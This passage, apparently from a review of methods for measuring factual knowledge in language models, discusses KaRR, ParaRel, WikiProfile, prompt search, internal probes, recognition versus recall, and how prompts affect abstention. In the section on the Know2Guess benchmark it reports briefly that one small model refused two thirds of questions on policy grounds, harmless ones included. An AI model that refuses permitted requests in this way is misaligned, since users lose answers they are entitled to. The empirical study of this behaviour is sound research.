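The relation ratio shows how much more likely "playwright" is in a sentence about Shakespeare's occupation than in other sentences about Shakespeare, such as "Shakespeare married a". The subject ratio shows how much more likely "playwright" is after "Shakespeare worked as a" than after the same sentence about other people, such as Thomas Edison. Each probability covers several wordings and alternative names. KaRR is the geometric mean of the two ratios, and a model that scores above 22 counts as knowing the fact.

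Dong and colleagues motivate their method with the example of the actor Jean Marais, whose native language a model can guess from his name. They say that separating the influence of the subject from that of the relation helps with such cases, but a hypothetical example shows a gap in this claim. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.8 as Marais's native language and 0.01 in other sentences about him. The relation ratio is then 80.

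- If the model gives "French" the same 0.8 for everybody, the subject ratio is 1 and KaRR is √80, or about 9. The model fails, as it should.
- If it guesses from names and gives "French" an average of 0.05 across other people, the subject ratio is 16 and KaRR is √1,280, or about 36. The model passes.

A model that had learned what Marais's native language is could produce the same numbers as the model that guesses it from his name. The subject ratio removes a default that applies to everyone, but the name is part of the subject, so a guess based on the name looks like information about the person.

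The fixed threshold is also harder to reach for common answers. If half the people in the comparison are native French speakers and the model knows this, the subject ratio can't exceed 2. To pass, the model would then need a relation ratio of at least 242, however well it knew the fact.

Dong and colleagues chose the threshold of 22 using one model, GPT2-XL from 2019. At this value, KaRR and people counted the same proportion of 200 sampled facts as known. They then applied the same threshold to 20 models. The 175-billion-parameter version of OPT scored highest, at 23% of facts.

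They also compared KaRR with human judgements of whether GPT2-XL knew each of 410 facts. Three people wrote varied prompts for each fact, and three others judged from the outputs whether the model knew it. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Against the human judgements, KaRR scored 0.43, and the ParaRel measure, which requires answers to be correct and consistent across rewordings, scored 0.22. Ignoring ties, this means KaRR ordered about 71% of pairs of facts as the human judgements did, compared with 61% for ParaRel. Averaging the probability of the right answer over several prompts scored 0.32, so part of KaRR's advantage over ParaRel may come from using probabilities and a wider range of prompts.

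These human judgements don't settle whether KaRR detects guessing, because the judges saw only the model's outputs.

A separate, more direct test used false facts, made by replacing right answers with wrong ones that GPT2-XL favoured when the subject was missing. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known, against 2.7% for ParaRel and none for the simple average, but the simple average also counted fewer true facts as known. The test covers default answers that come from the relation, but not guesses based on names.

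KaRR needs the model's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models. It also treats "Swan of Avon" as another name for Shakespeare, so a model that doesn't recognise the nickname can lose points on a fact it knows.

### Later corrections

In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) correct for the default answer inside the model. They run each question once normally and once with the subject blanked out, then subtract the second internal representation from the first before the model chooses an answer. When they asked BERT-base about the religion of a blanked-out subject, it gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. Before the subtraction, it also answered "Christian" for Albanians. Afterwards, it gave the benchmark's answer, "Muslim".

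Always giving the default answer was correct for up to 16.5% of LAMA questions with automatically optimised prompts, but only 5.2% with hand-written ones. The correction lowered LAMA scores, as expected if some correct answers were defaults. The researchers tested the correction on BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2 7B. Like KaRR's subject ratio, it does not correct for guesses based on names.

To collect examples of real recall, Saynova and colleagues started with correct answers that were stable across rewordings. They then removed cases where the name or the template alone could have suggested the answer, and used Wikipedia page views to judge whether the model was likely to have memorised the fact. They found examples for 601 facts in Llama 2 13B and 191 in GPT-2 XL. They describe the filters as "leaky", and some questionable cases got through, including guesses based on the names of things other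 than people.

They also trained a small classifier to distinguish recall, shortcuts such as guessing from names, unstable guesses, and text that didn't state a fact. Its inputs were measurements of which internal parts of a model affected the model's answer. It was right 72–78% of the time across three models, where chance was 25%. This suggests that recall and guessing can differ inside a model even when the answers agree, although the classifier's training labels came from the same imperfect filters.

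### Converse's model of survey answers

Political scientists have faced a similar problem with survey respondents. In the 1960s, Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in several interviews and found that many had changed sides. His "black-and-white" model divided them into people with real opinions, who never changed their answers, and people without opinions, who answered at random.

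The model can be used to estimate how many stable answers are luck. On a two-sided question, a random answer matches the previous one half the time. If 20% of people change sides, another 20% must have answered at random and matched by chance, which leaves 60% with real opinions. The same reasoning works for the language model in the earlier example. Ignoring slips, if it guesses independently on 30% of facts, its answers to two wordings will differ on 22.5% of all facts, since three quarters of such pairs differ. Dividing 22.5% by three quarters recovers the 30%. But if half of the guesses come from a default, the answers differ on only 11.25% of facts, and the estimate falls to 15% because the method counts every default as knowledge.

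Later research also questions whether unstable answers are guesses. Hill and Kriesi (2001) extended Converse's model to include people who change their opinions for good reasons, and their results suggested that the remaining unstable respondents were not answering at random. Jenke and King (2026) repeated identical two-option questions within the same survey. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, which under Converse's model would mean that 46% had no opinion. But people changed their answers almost as often when they had fixed knowledge of their preferences and the questions were well designed. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people respond. If language models are similarly erratic about facts they know, an estimate based on Converse's model would count some of that knowledge as guessing.

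## Benchmarks that reword questions with known answers

When the right answers are already known, a tester can check whether a model's answers are correct as well as whether they agree across rewordings. Several benchmarks work this way, but their rules for counting a fact as known differ. The choice of rule can double or halve the number of facts a model seems to know.

### ParaRel

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues extended LAMA, which mostly had one template per relation, into the benchmark ParaRel, which has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 for each. For the channel that first showed a television series, for example, the templates include "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]". The researchers took some templates from an earlier automatic collection after removing the bad ones, found others by searching Wikipedia, and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students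 then judged 156 of the rewordings and agreed that the meaning was the same in 95.5% of cases.

The agreement score covers only the 31 relations in which each subject has a single right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one and then the other has not contradicted itself. As in the table of four capitals, agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match. For a relation with n templates, that is:

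agreement = matching pairs ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight templates give 28 pairs. If seven answers match and one differs, 21 pairs match, so agreement is 75%. If the answers split evenly between two cities, agreement is 43%. The researchers averaged the score within each relation and then across relations.

They also reported how often a model was right on LAMA's original wording, on every wording and on at least one wording. The models in the table date from 2018 and 2019.

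| Model | Agreement | Right on LAMA's wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.1% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.3% | 43.2% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 52.1% | 41.7% | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| Always the most common answer | 100% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs, and it answered every wording correctly for 29.5% of facts. All the pairs for those facts match, so they account for 29.5 points of the 61.1% agreement. The other 31.6 points come from facts that it got wrong on at least one wording.

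Elazar and colleagues also measured agreement separately for facts that BERT-large never got right, where 48.1% of the pairs still matched, and for facts that it got right at least once, where 65.2% did. By Bayes' rule, a single matching pair multiplies the odds that BERT-large can produce the right answer under some wording by only about 1.4. Wrong answers may match this often partly because the models had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation. The list for the relation about continents has only five entries, so wrong answers have few ways to differ.

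Agreement also improved when BERT was trained with an extra penalty for giving different answers to different templates, even on relations left out of this training. A high score may therefore partly reflect how a model was trained to answer, not only how many facts it has stored.

### Larger models and retrieved text

ParaRel listed two answers as correct for some facts. For example, the SNES-CD, a games device, appeared once with Sony as its maker and once with Nintendo. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form…*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) removed such duplicates. They also removed the whole relation for official languages, because many countries have several. Their cleaned version, ParaRel*, has 21,830 facts and 30 relations.

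The researchers used the benchmark to test whether larger models answer reworded questions more consistently. They also tested Atlas, a model that looks up 20 Wikipedia passages before answering.

| Model | Agreement | Right on LAMA's wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, with passages | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Atlas-base, without passages | 60% | 41% | 24% |
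| BERT-large | 60% | 48% | 29% |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger raised agreement by only four points, while giving Atlas retrieved passages raised it by fourteen. Atlas's developers had not adapted it to work without passages, which may have exaggerated their benefit. But BERT-large, which is slightly larger than Atlas-base and uses no passages, also scored 60%, so the passages probably account for most of the gain.

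Agreement that comes from retrieved text isn't evidence that the model has stored the fact. If Atlas retrieves a passage with the fact that the painter Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh, it can copy the answer for every wording of the question. Even with retrieval, it got every wording right for only 42% of facts.

Hagström and colleagues also found that features of the benchmark affected agreement in all the models. In 12 of the 30 relations, some possible answers overlap in meaning. Someone born in Glasgow was also born in Scotland, but a model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another is scored as inconsistent. Some templates produce awkward sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", which may affect a model's answers. In other cases the subject's name contains the answer, as with the Nokia N9, a phone made by Nokia, so a model can answer consistently without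 having stored anything about the phone.

### WikiProfile

WikiProfile, the benchmark of Calderon and colleagues, uses full questions instead of short templates and covers much newer models. One of its 2,150 facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions:

- Two prompts supply the Wikipedia text that leads up to the answer. One breaks off just before Paterson's name, and the other ends with a question about the bassist.
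- Two direct questions ask for the bassist without supplying the text. One stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is more conversational, with "the three guys from Friends Again".
- Two reverse questions give Paterson's name and ask for the band, again in a formal and a conversational wording.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

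Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and, with the help of Google Search, rejected any that had more than one answer. If any question about a fact was rejected, the whole fact was dropped. The researchers then inspected 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43. They found three errors in a further sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had failed, so a few of the recorded failures are probably due to faulty questions.

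A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the prompts with Wikipedia text, and as known if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. These rules are versions of the one-wording and all-wordings criteria, respectively.

To pass a question, a model must answer it correctly in at least five of eight attempts, so a single lucky answer is not enough. But because the model must pass all four questions about a fact, it will fail on some facts by chance. If it has an 80% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, whichever question it gets, it will pass any one question 94% of the time but all four only 79% of the time.

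The table shows results for six of the 13 models. "Reasoning" means that the model could write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Encodes | Knows without reasoning | Knows with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
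| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Without reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro could not recall 25.8% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 could not recall 33.7%. A tester using only the four questions would conclude that GPT-5 lacks more than a third of the facts, although it could produce nearly all of those answers when given the original text.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that these facts are stored but hard to recall. The model might instead be guessing from context, since a passage about a Glasgow band from the 1980s narrows down the possible bassists. The researchers guarded against this by choosing answers that were hard to guess and did not appear in the passage. They also point out that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 and similar models could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. This supports their interpretation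 but doesn't prove it, because a fact that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easy to work out by reasoning.

The gap between encoding and knowing was wider for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Failing the all-wordings criterion on an obscure fact is therefore weaker evidence that the model has not stored it than failing on a popular one.

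### Whether reverse questions are rewordings

Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as a statement that links two things, so they count questions about either one as questions about the same fact. They have a good case. If Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, then Love and Money is the band he formed with them. A person who accepted the first statement but denied the second would seem not to understand the first.

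Still, a reverse question is better classed as a related question than as a rewording, because it has a different answer. "Bobby Paterson" and "Love and Money" can both be right, but they can't match, so ParaRel's measure of agreement does not apply to them. A reverse question may also need extra information. *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but many other films could have premiered there, so the reverse question also has to name the director, Paola Cortellesi.

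The distinction has a large effect on the results. GPT-5 passed both direct wordings for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed all four questions for only about 65% of them. Roughly half of its recall failures therefore came from reverse questions alone. When the reverse questions were multiple choice, most of the models found them no harder than the direct ones, which suggests that they had stored the link but could not produce the name. (Multiple choice makes other things easier too, as the next section explains.)

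Calderon and colleagues also compared the formal and conversational wordings and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. Each test compared the share of questions that a model passed under each wording, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out, as they did for Germany and Kazakhstan in the table of four capitals. The result shows that neither wording was harder overall, but not that the model gave the same answers to both.

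### Right on one wording and right on all of them

Faghih and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings, with instructions such as to change the order of clauses or sound more polite. They discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the questions in each remaining pair had the same meaning, and a separate program checked that each version implied the other.

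A model that writes and approves its own rewordings could repeat its own mistakes, so the researchers had GPT-5 also approve the rewordings for a set of school mathematics problems. The verdict on GPT-4.1's original answer differed from the majority verdict across rewordings for 3.1% of the problems before this check and 2.0% after it. For GPT-3.5, the figure stayed close to 13%. Bad rewordings may therefore explain a fair part of the small instability in strong models, but very little of the instability in weak ones. Human annotators had already approved 97–98% of the rewordings of the factual questions.

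The next table gives results for two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA contains short questions that are hard for language models, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

| Model | SimpleQA, original wording | At least one wording | Every wording | TruthfulQA, original wording | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
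| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.1% | 52.3% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |

GPT-4.1 knew half of the SimpleQA facts by the one-wording criterion and a quarter by the all-wordings criterion. It was the newest proprietary model in the study, so the table does not show how large the gap is for today's leading models.

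Small Qwen 3 models had the highest rates of changed verdicts (23%) and conflicting verdicts (47%). For GPT-4.1, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict for only 9% of TruthfulQA questions. Its verdicts conflicted for 30% of SimpleQA questions and 21% of TruthfulQA questions.

The 21% figure is puzzling. If GPT-4.1 was right on at least one wording for 85.7% of the TruthfulQA questions and on every wording for 58.5%, it must have received mixed verdicts on 27.2%. The conflict rates most likely leave out the original wording, in which case they understate how often rewording changed the verdict.

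A model can get a mixed verdict by declining to answer some wordings, without ever giving two different answers. The researchers' instructions allowed the models to say that they didn't know, and GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1. A model that answers correctly four times and declines once fails the all-wordings criterion, just as it would if it had given a wrong answer. GPT-4o's very low score on that criterion may therefore partly reflect caution.

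Faghih and colleagues defend counting a fact as known if the model gets it right in at least one wording, arguing that lucky guesses are rare in open questions. Thousands of cities could be the capital of France, they say, so a model that names Paris even once has probably learned it. This argument assumes that models guess at random, but a default answer can be right far more often than one time in thousands.

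They also tested whether models could use this knowledge by telling each one to write several rewordings of a SimpleQA question, consider them all, and then give one answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, a small part of the gap between its original score and its one-wording score, while GPT-4o did slightly worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. At least for GPT-3.5, much of the effect seems to have come from guessing more often.

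### Searching for the wording that works

A fixed list of rewordings may simply lack the one that would have worked. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, take the one-wording criterion to its limit by searching for the best wording for each fact. They divide facts into three groups:

- *Prompt-agnostic knowledge:* the model gives the right answer under every wording.
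- *Prompt-sensitive knowledge:* it gives the right answer under some wordings but not others.
- *Unanswerable knowledge:* it gives the right answer under none.

A model "gives the right answer" here if it assigns that answer a probability above a threshold of at least one half. The researchers place both prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts within the model's "knowledge boundary".

Nobody can try every possible wording, so they used a method that improves a question in small steps. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The search adjusts those numbers in whatever direction makes the right answer more likely, and replaces them with a real word whenever they come close to one. To stop the question from changing into something else, the method adds two penalties. It tries to minimise the sum

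−log P(right answer) + λ₁ × (change in meaning) + λ₂ × (distance from real words)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The change in meaning is the distance between the model's own internal representations of the old question and the new one.

The table shows how many facts each model got right on ParaRel and how often it gave a specified false answer in CounterFact, a collection of false statements.

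| Model | ParaRel, one random wording | Any given wording | Searched wording | False facts, one random wording | Any given wording | Searched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.4% | 54.8% | 71.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 23.2% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | 9.3% | 18.2% | 47.7% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 2 seemed to know almost four times as many facts as GPT-2 with a random wording, but only one and a half times as many with a wording chosen by search. If the search is sound, GPT-2's main weakness on this test was handling unfamiliar wording.

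The search has access to the right answer, so it could produce a question that hints at an answer the model never learned. In one published example, the model had to complete a sentence saying that the plant Isatis tinctoria "is a source of" something, and the right answer was "indigo". The search changed the ending to "a source of the natural dye". A model that knew nothing about the plant could now guess indigo, since it is one of the best-known natural dyes. Other changes look harmless, such as replacing "The" at the start of a sentence with a marker for the beginning of a text.

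Yin and colleagues use the false facts to address the worry that the search could force a model to give any answer. If it could, it should also have made the models give false answers. It rarely did, and with Llama 2 it did so barely more often than the ordinary wordings did. AutoPrompt, an older search method that does not try to preserve meaning, got Llama 2 to give the false answer 88% of the time. The worry is therefore justified for an unrestricted search, and the penalties clearly help.

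Prompting a model into stating a false fact is harder than prompting it into answering a question about something it never learned, because it may already have the true answer stored. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will resist a prompt that pushes it towards Rome, but a small hint may be enough to determine its answer about Isatis tinctoria if it has learned nothing about the plant. A better test would use true facts that a model could not have learned, for example because they date from after its training, with answers that are as easy to guess as those in ParaRel.

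The researchers also asked three students whether a sample of 200 searched prompts kept the original meaning. For Llama 2, 16.7% did not, and the search gained 16.6 points over the ordinary wordings. The changes in meaning could explain that whole gain if every changed prompt produced a right answer that no ordinary wording would have produced, but they probably explain less of it. For GPT-2, 19.5% of the prompts changed meaning and the search gained 29.5 points, so even the same assumption would leave about ten points unexplained.

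The false facts also show a problem with the one-wording criterion itself. Llama 2 seemed to know 1.3% of them when tested with one random wording, and 3.3% when the researchers accepted any of the given wordings. The extra attempts more than doubled this share before any search began.

### Knowledge that answers miss

All of these methods depend on the answers a model produces, but Gekhman and colleagues asked whether a model may contain information that does not appear in its answers. They scored possible answers in two ways and, for each, measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. External scores use the probabilities the model gives to words, including the probability of "True" when it is asked whether an answer is right. The internal score comes from a probe that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is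 right.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from each model and added the right answer if it was missing.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The list of candidates had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma gave the right answer the higher probability in three of those pairs. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

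The internal score was higher than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The advantage averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer the model had given.

The researchers trained the probe on different questions from the ones used to test it, so that it would not learn the tested facts during training. The probe may also have learned to recognise answers that the model finds likely, but this would have worked against the result, because the answers in question were so unlikely that the model never gave them. However, the probe's success is closer to recognition than to recall. A person may fail to remember an author's name but pick it out at once from a list, and people disagree about whether that counts as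 knowing it.

The finding means that a model can fail the one-wording criterion even after 1,000 attempts on a fact it has some information about. The researchers resampled answers to only one wording of each question, so the finding does not show that rewording would have failed too. Another wording might have produced "Volvo Buses". The models were also small, and the gap may be different in larger ones.

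### One set of answers under seven rules

The following invented example shows how much the result depends on the rule. For each of six capitals, a model answers three wordings of a question and one reverse question, such as "Thimphu is the capital of which country?" The tester then tries a prompt with an encyclopaedia passage that leads up to the answer, and a wording found by searching. The last column shows which answer a probe ranks highest.

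| Country (capital) | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Reverse question | With passage | Searched wording | Probe's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Tokyo) | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Bhutan (Thimphu) | Thimphu | Thimphu | Thimphu | Nepal | Thimphu | Thimphu | Thimphu |
| Turkey (Ankara) | Ankara | Istanbul | Ankara | Turkey | Ankara | Ankara | Ankara |
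| Kazakhstan (Astana) | Almaty | Astana | Almaty | Kazakhstan | Astana | Astana | Almaty |
| Myanmar (Naypyidaw) | Yangon | Yangon | Yangon | Myanmar | Naypyidaw | Naypyidaw | Naypyidaw |
| Palau (Ngerulmud) | Koror | Koror | Koror | Micronesia | Koror | Ngerulmud | Koror |

The rules below simplify those of the benchmarks. WikiProfile, for instance, uses two reverse questions and eight answers to each question.

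| Rule for knowing a fact | Similar to | Facts known | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on wording 1 | LAMA | Japan, Bhutan, Turkey | 3 |
| Right on at least one of the three wordings | One-wording criterion | Japan, Bhutan, Turkey, Kazakhstan | 4 |
| Right on all three wordings | All-wordings criterion | Japan, Bhutan | 2 |
| Right on all three wordings and the reverse question | "Knows" in WikiProfile | Japan | 1 |
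| Right with the passage | "Encodes" in WikiProfile | All except Palau | 5 |
| Right on the searched wording | Yin and colleagues | All six | 6 |
| Right answer ranked highest by the probe | Gekhman and colleagues | Japan, Bhutan, Turkey, Myanmar | 4 |

Depending on the criterion, the same model knows between one and six of the facts. Criteria that give the same count can also disagree about which facts it knows. The one-wording criterion and the probe both give a count of four, but the first includes Kazakhstan and the second includes Myanmar. The model named Astana once, perhaps by luck, although the probe points to Almaty. It never named Naypyidaw without help, getting all three ordinary answers wrong, but the passage and the probe both suggest that it has stored the name. If the tester wants to know whether people can rely on the model's answers, the all-wordings criterion is the most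 useful of the seven, and Myanmar should count as a failure. But the Myanmar row is better evidence that the model learned a fact in training than the single right answer for Kazakhstan is.

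## Question formats and probing methods that disagree

Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may pick Canberra from a list of four cities, yet answer "Sydney" when there is no list. The two formats would lead a tester to opposite verdicts about whether the model knows the fact. The verdict can also depend on whether the instructions tell the model to guess or to admit that it doesn't know, and on how the tester interprets the model's behaviour.

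### Recognition and recall

A multiple-choice question requires recognition, because the model only has to choose the right answer from a list, while an open question requires recall, because the model has to produce the answer itself. Multiple choice is also easier because the options show how precise the answer should be (Glasgow or Scotland, for instance), some are easy to rule out, and a blind guess among four is right a quarter of the time.

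In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and open questions. They left out questions that made sense only with the options, and wrote three wordings for each format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right.

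| Model | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| GLM4-32B | 89.9% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 15.3% |

Guessing inflates the true-or-false scores in the middle column, because a model that answered at random would get half the questions right. GLM4-9B got 62.6% right. If it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 25%, since guessing would get half of the other 75% right. That is close to its scores on gap-filling (24.8%) and open questions (26.6%), so its advantage on true-or-false statements may be entirely due to luck. It scored 47.7% on multiple choice. With four options per question, the same correction lowers this to about 30%, so the model still did better at recognizing answers than at recalling them.

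The last column shows that GLM4-9B solved 12.1% of the questions in all four formats. If it had known the same 25% of answers in every format, it would have solved at least 25% in all four, because lucky guesses can only raise that share. So which answers it knows differs between formats, as well as how many.

For a single four-option question, the usual correction for guessing is simpler:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − ¼) ÷ ¾

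*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ability to name who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers with its ability to pick the authors out from four groups of names, and it corrects for guessing.

Recall can also get worse while recognition stays the same. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 after further training, although its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first piece of the right answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking of possible next words, so the model had probably not lost the facts. Some of the fall could come from the model phrasing right answers differently, because the open questions required an exact match. Calderon and colleagues found a similar split between the two formats with their reverse questions.

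### The same fact in a longer answer

People often ask for several facts at once. The model then has to keep track of each request and fit every fact into a text it has already begun. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether this changes what a model gets right. Its benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. Each topic has five short questions and one long question that asks for the same five facts. The researchers tested 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers.

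They calculated two scores:

alignment = share of facts with the same verdict (right or wrong) in both answers

signed alignment = share right in both − share wrong in both

Nearly every model had an alignment of 73–78%, but signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times. With an alignment of 75%, a signed score of −0.01 means that the model was right both times on 37% of facts and wrong both times on 38%. A score of −0.51 means that it was right both times on 12% and wrong both times on 63%.

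Two wrong answers count as aligned even if they differ. If a war lasted from 264 to 241 BCE, the answers "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" align because both are wrong. A model that fails both times may therefore not be repeating the same error. With this rule, ul Islam and colleagues wanted to separate missing knowledge (wrong both times) from failed retrieval (right only once).

All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The model that wrote the questions may have tended to put the easiest facts first, which could explain some of this decline. Accuracy was 57% after four right answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones, compared with a baseline of 30%. A run of right answers is also a sign that the topic is familiar, which would make the next answer more likely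 to be right even without the momentum that ul Islam and colleagues describe.

They then looked inside four small Qwen models to see which parts mattered most for producing each answer. The short and long answers relied on more similar parts when both were right than when only one was. A classifier using these similarities could tell the two cases apart about three quarters of the time, compared with half by chance. This fits the idea that a long question can lead a model to retrieve a fact by a different route, but it doesn't show that the different route caused the error. Right and wrong answers contain different words, which might be why they rely on different parts.

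### Telling a model to guess or to admit ignorance

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, varied the instructions and kept the questions the same. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions in four zones:

- *Zone A* has 420 questions from public datasets on relatively well-known matters.
- *Zone B* has 300 on less well-known matters.
- *Zone C* has 240 public questions with an added difficulty, such as a wrong answer that the question mentions as plausible.
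- *Zone D* has 240 invented questions with no supported answer, such as who painted a mural in the civic hall of "Alderport". The right response is to say "don't know".

The standard prompt allows a model to answer, say that it doesn't know, or refuse on policy grounds. It restricts "don't know" to cases where the answer is unknown or the question doesn't determine it. A compact version opens with "Answer the question or explicitly abstain", and a third prompt labels the question and the response. The fourth removes the option to abstain and asks for a best guess. The table shows results on the 1,080 questions reserved for testing, for two of the three models that received all four prompts.

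| Model | Prompt | Right, zones A–C | "Don't know", zones A–C | "Don't know", zone D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Best guess | 35.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 41.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Compact | 37.5% | 6.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Labelled | 44.2% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Best guess | 32.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Standard | 27.7% | 32.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Compact | 36.2% | 12.1% | 47.4% |
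| Qwen 2.5 3B | Labelled | 21.6% | 36.2% | 69.0% |

Llama 3 8B seems almost unable to tell when it lacks an answer with the standard prompt, but fairly good at it with the compact prompt. Qwen 2.5 3B got 8.5 percentage points more of the answerable questions right with the compact prompt than with the standard one, so it could have answered at least some of the questions to which it responded "don't know". Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 29.2% of these answerable questions right when told to guess, but only 8.2% with the standard prompt. With the standard prompt, it also refused two thirds of all questions on policy grounds, including harmless ones.

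In the table, Llama 3 8B did worse when told to guess than with the standard prompt. It hardly ever answered "don't know" with that prompt, so a change in how often it answered can't explain the difference. The instruction to guess may have changed how the model phrased its answers, and the benchmark accepts an answer only if it matches a listed one after minor tidying.

Of the nine models tested, Qwen 3 8B said "don't know" to every question in zone D, but also to 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen 3.5 9B had the best balance, with 48.3% of the answerable questions right, 5.7% of them declined, and 92.5% of zone D declined. Even that result doesn't prove that the model can tell what it knows. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on patterns of letters and words, and it separated zone D from the other zones with an AUROC of 0.98. A language model could have picked up on the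 same patterns, such as the frequent mentions of observatories and festivals.

### Six ways to decide whether a model knows

Researchers have also developed probing methods, which sort questions into those a model knows and those it doesn't without checking each answer against the truth. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, compared six of them on multiple-choice questions:

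- *Token probability* accepts an answer as known if the model gives it a high enough probability.
- *Stated confidence* asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and accepts it above a threshold.
- *Internal classifier* trains a probe to predict whether the model knows the answer.
- *Self-check* asks the model whether its own answer is true or false.
- *More information* asks whether the model needs more information, and takes "yes" to mean that it doesn't know.
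- *None of the above* adds that phrase as an option, and takes choosing it as a sign of ignorance.

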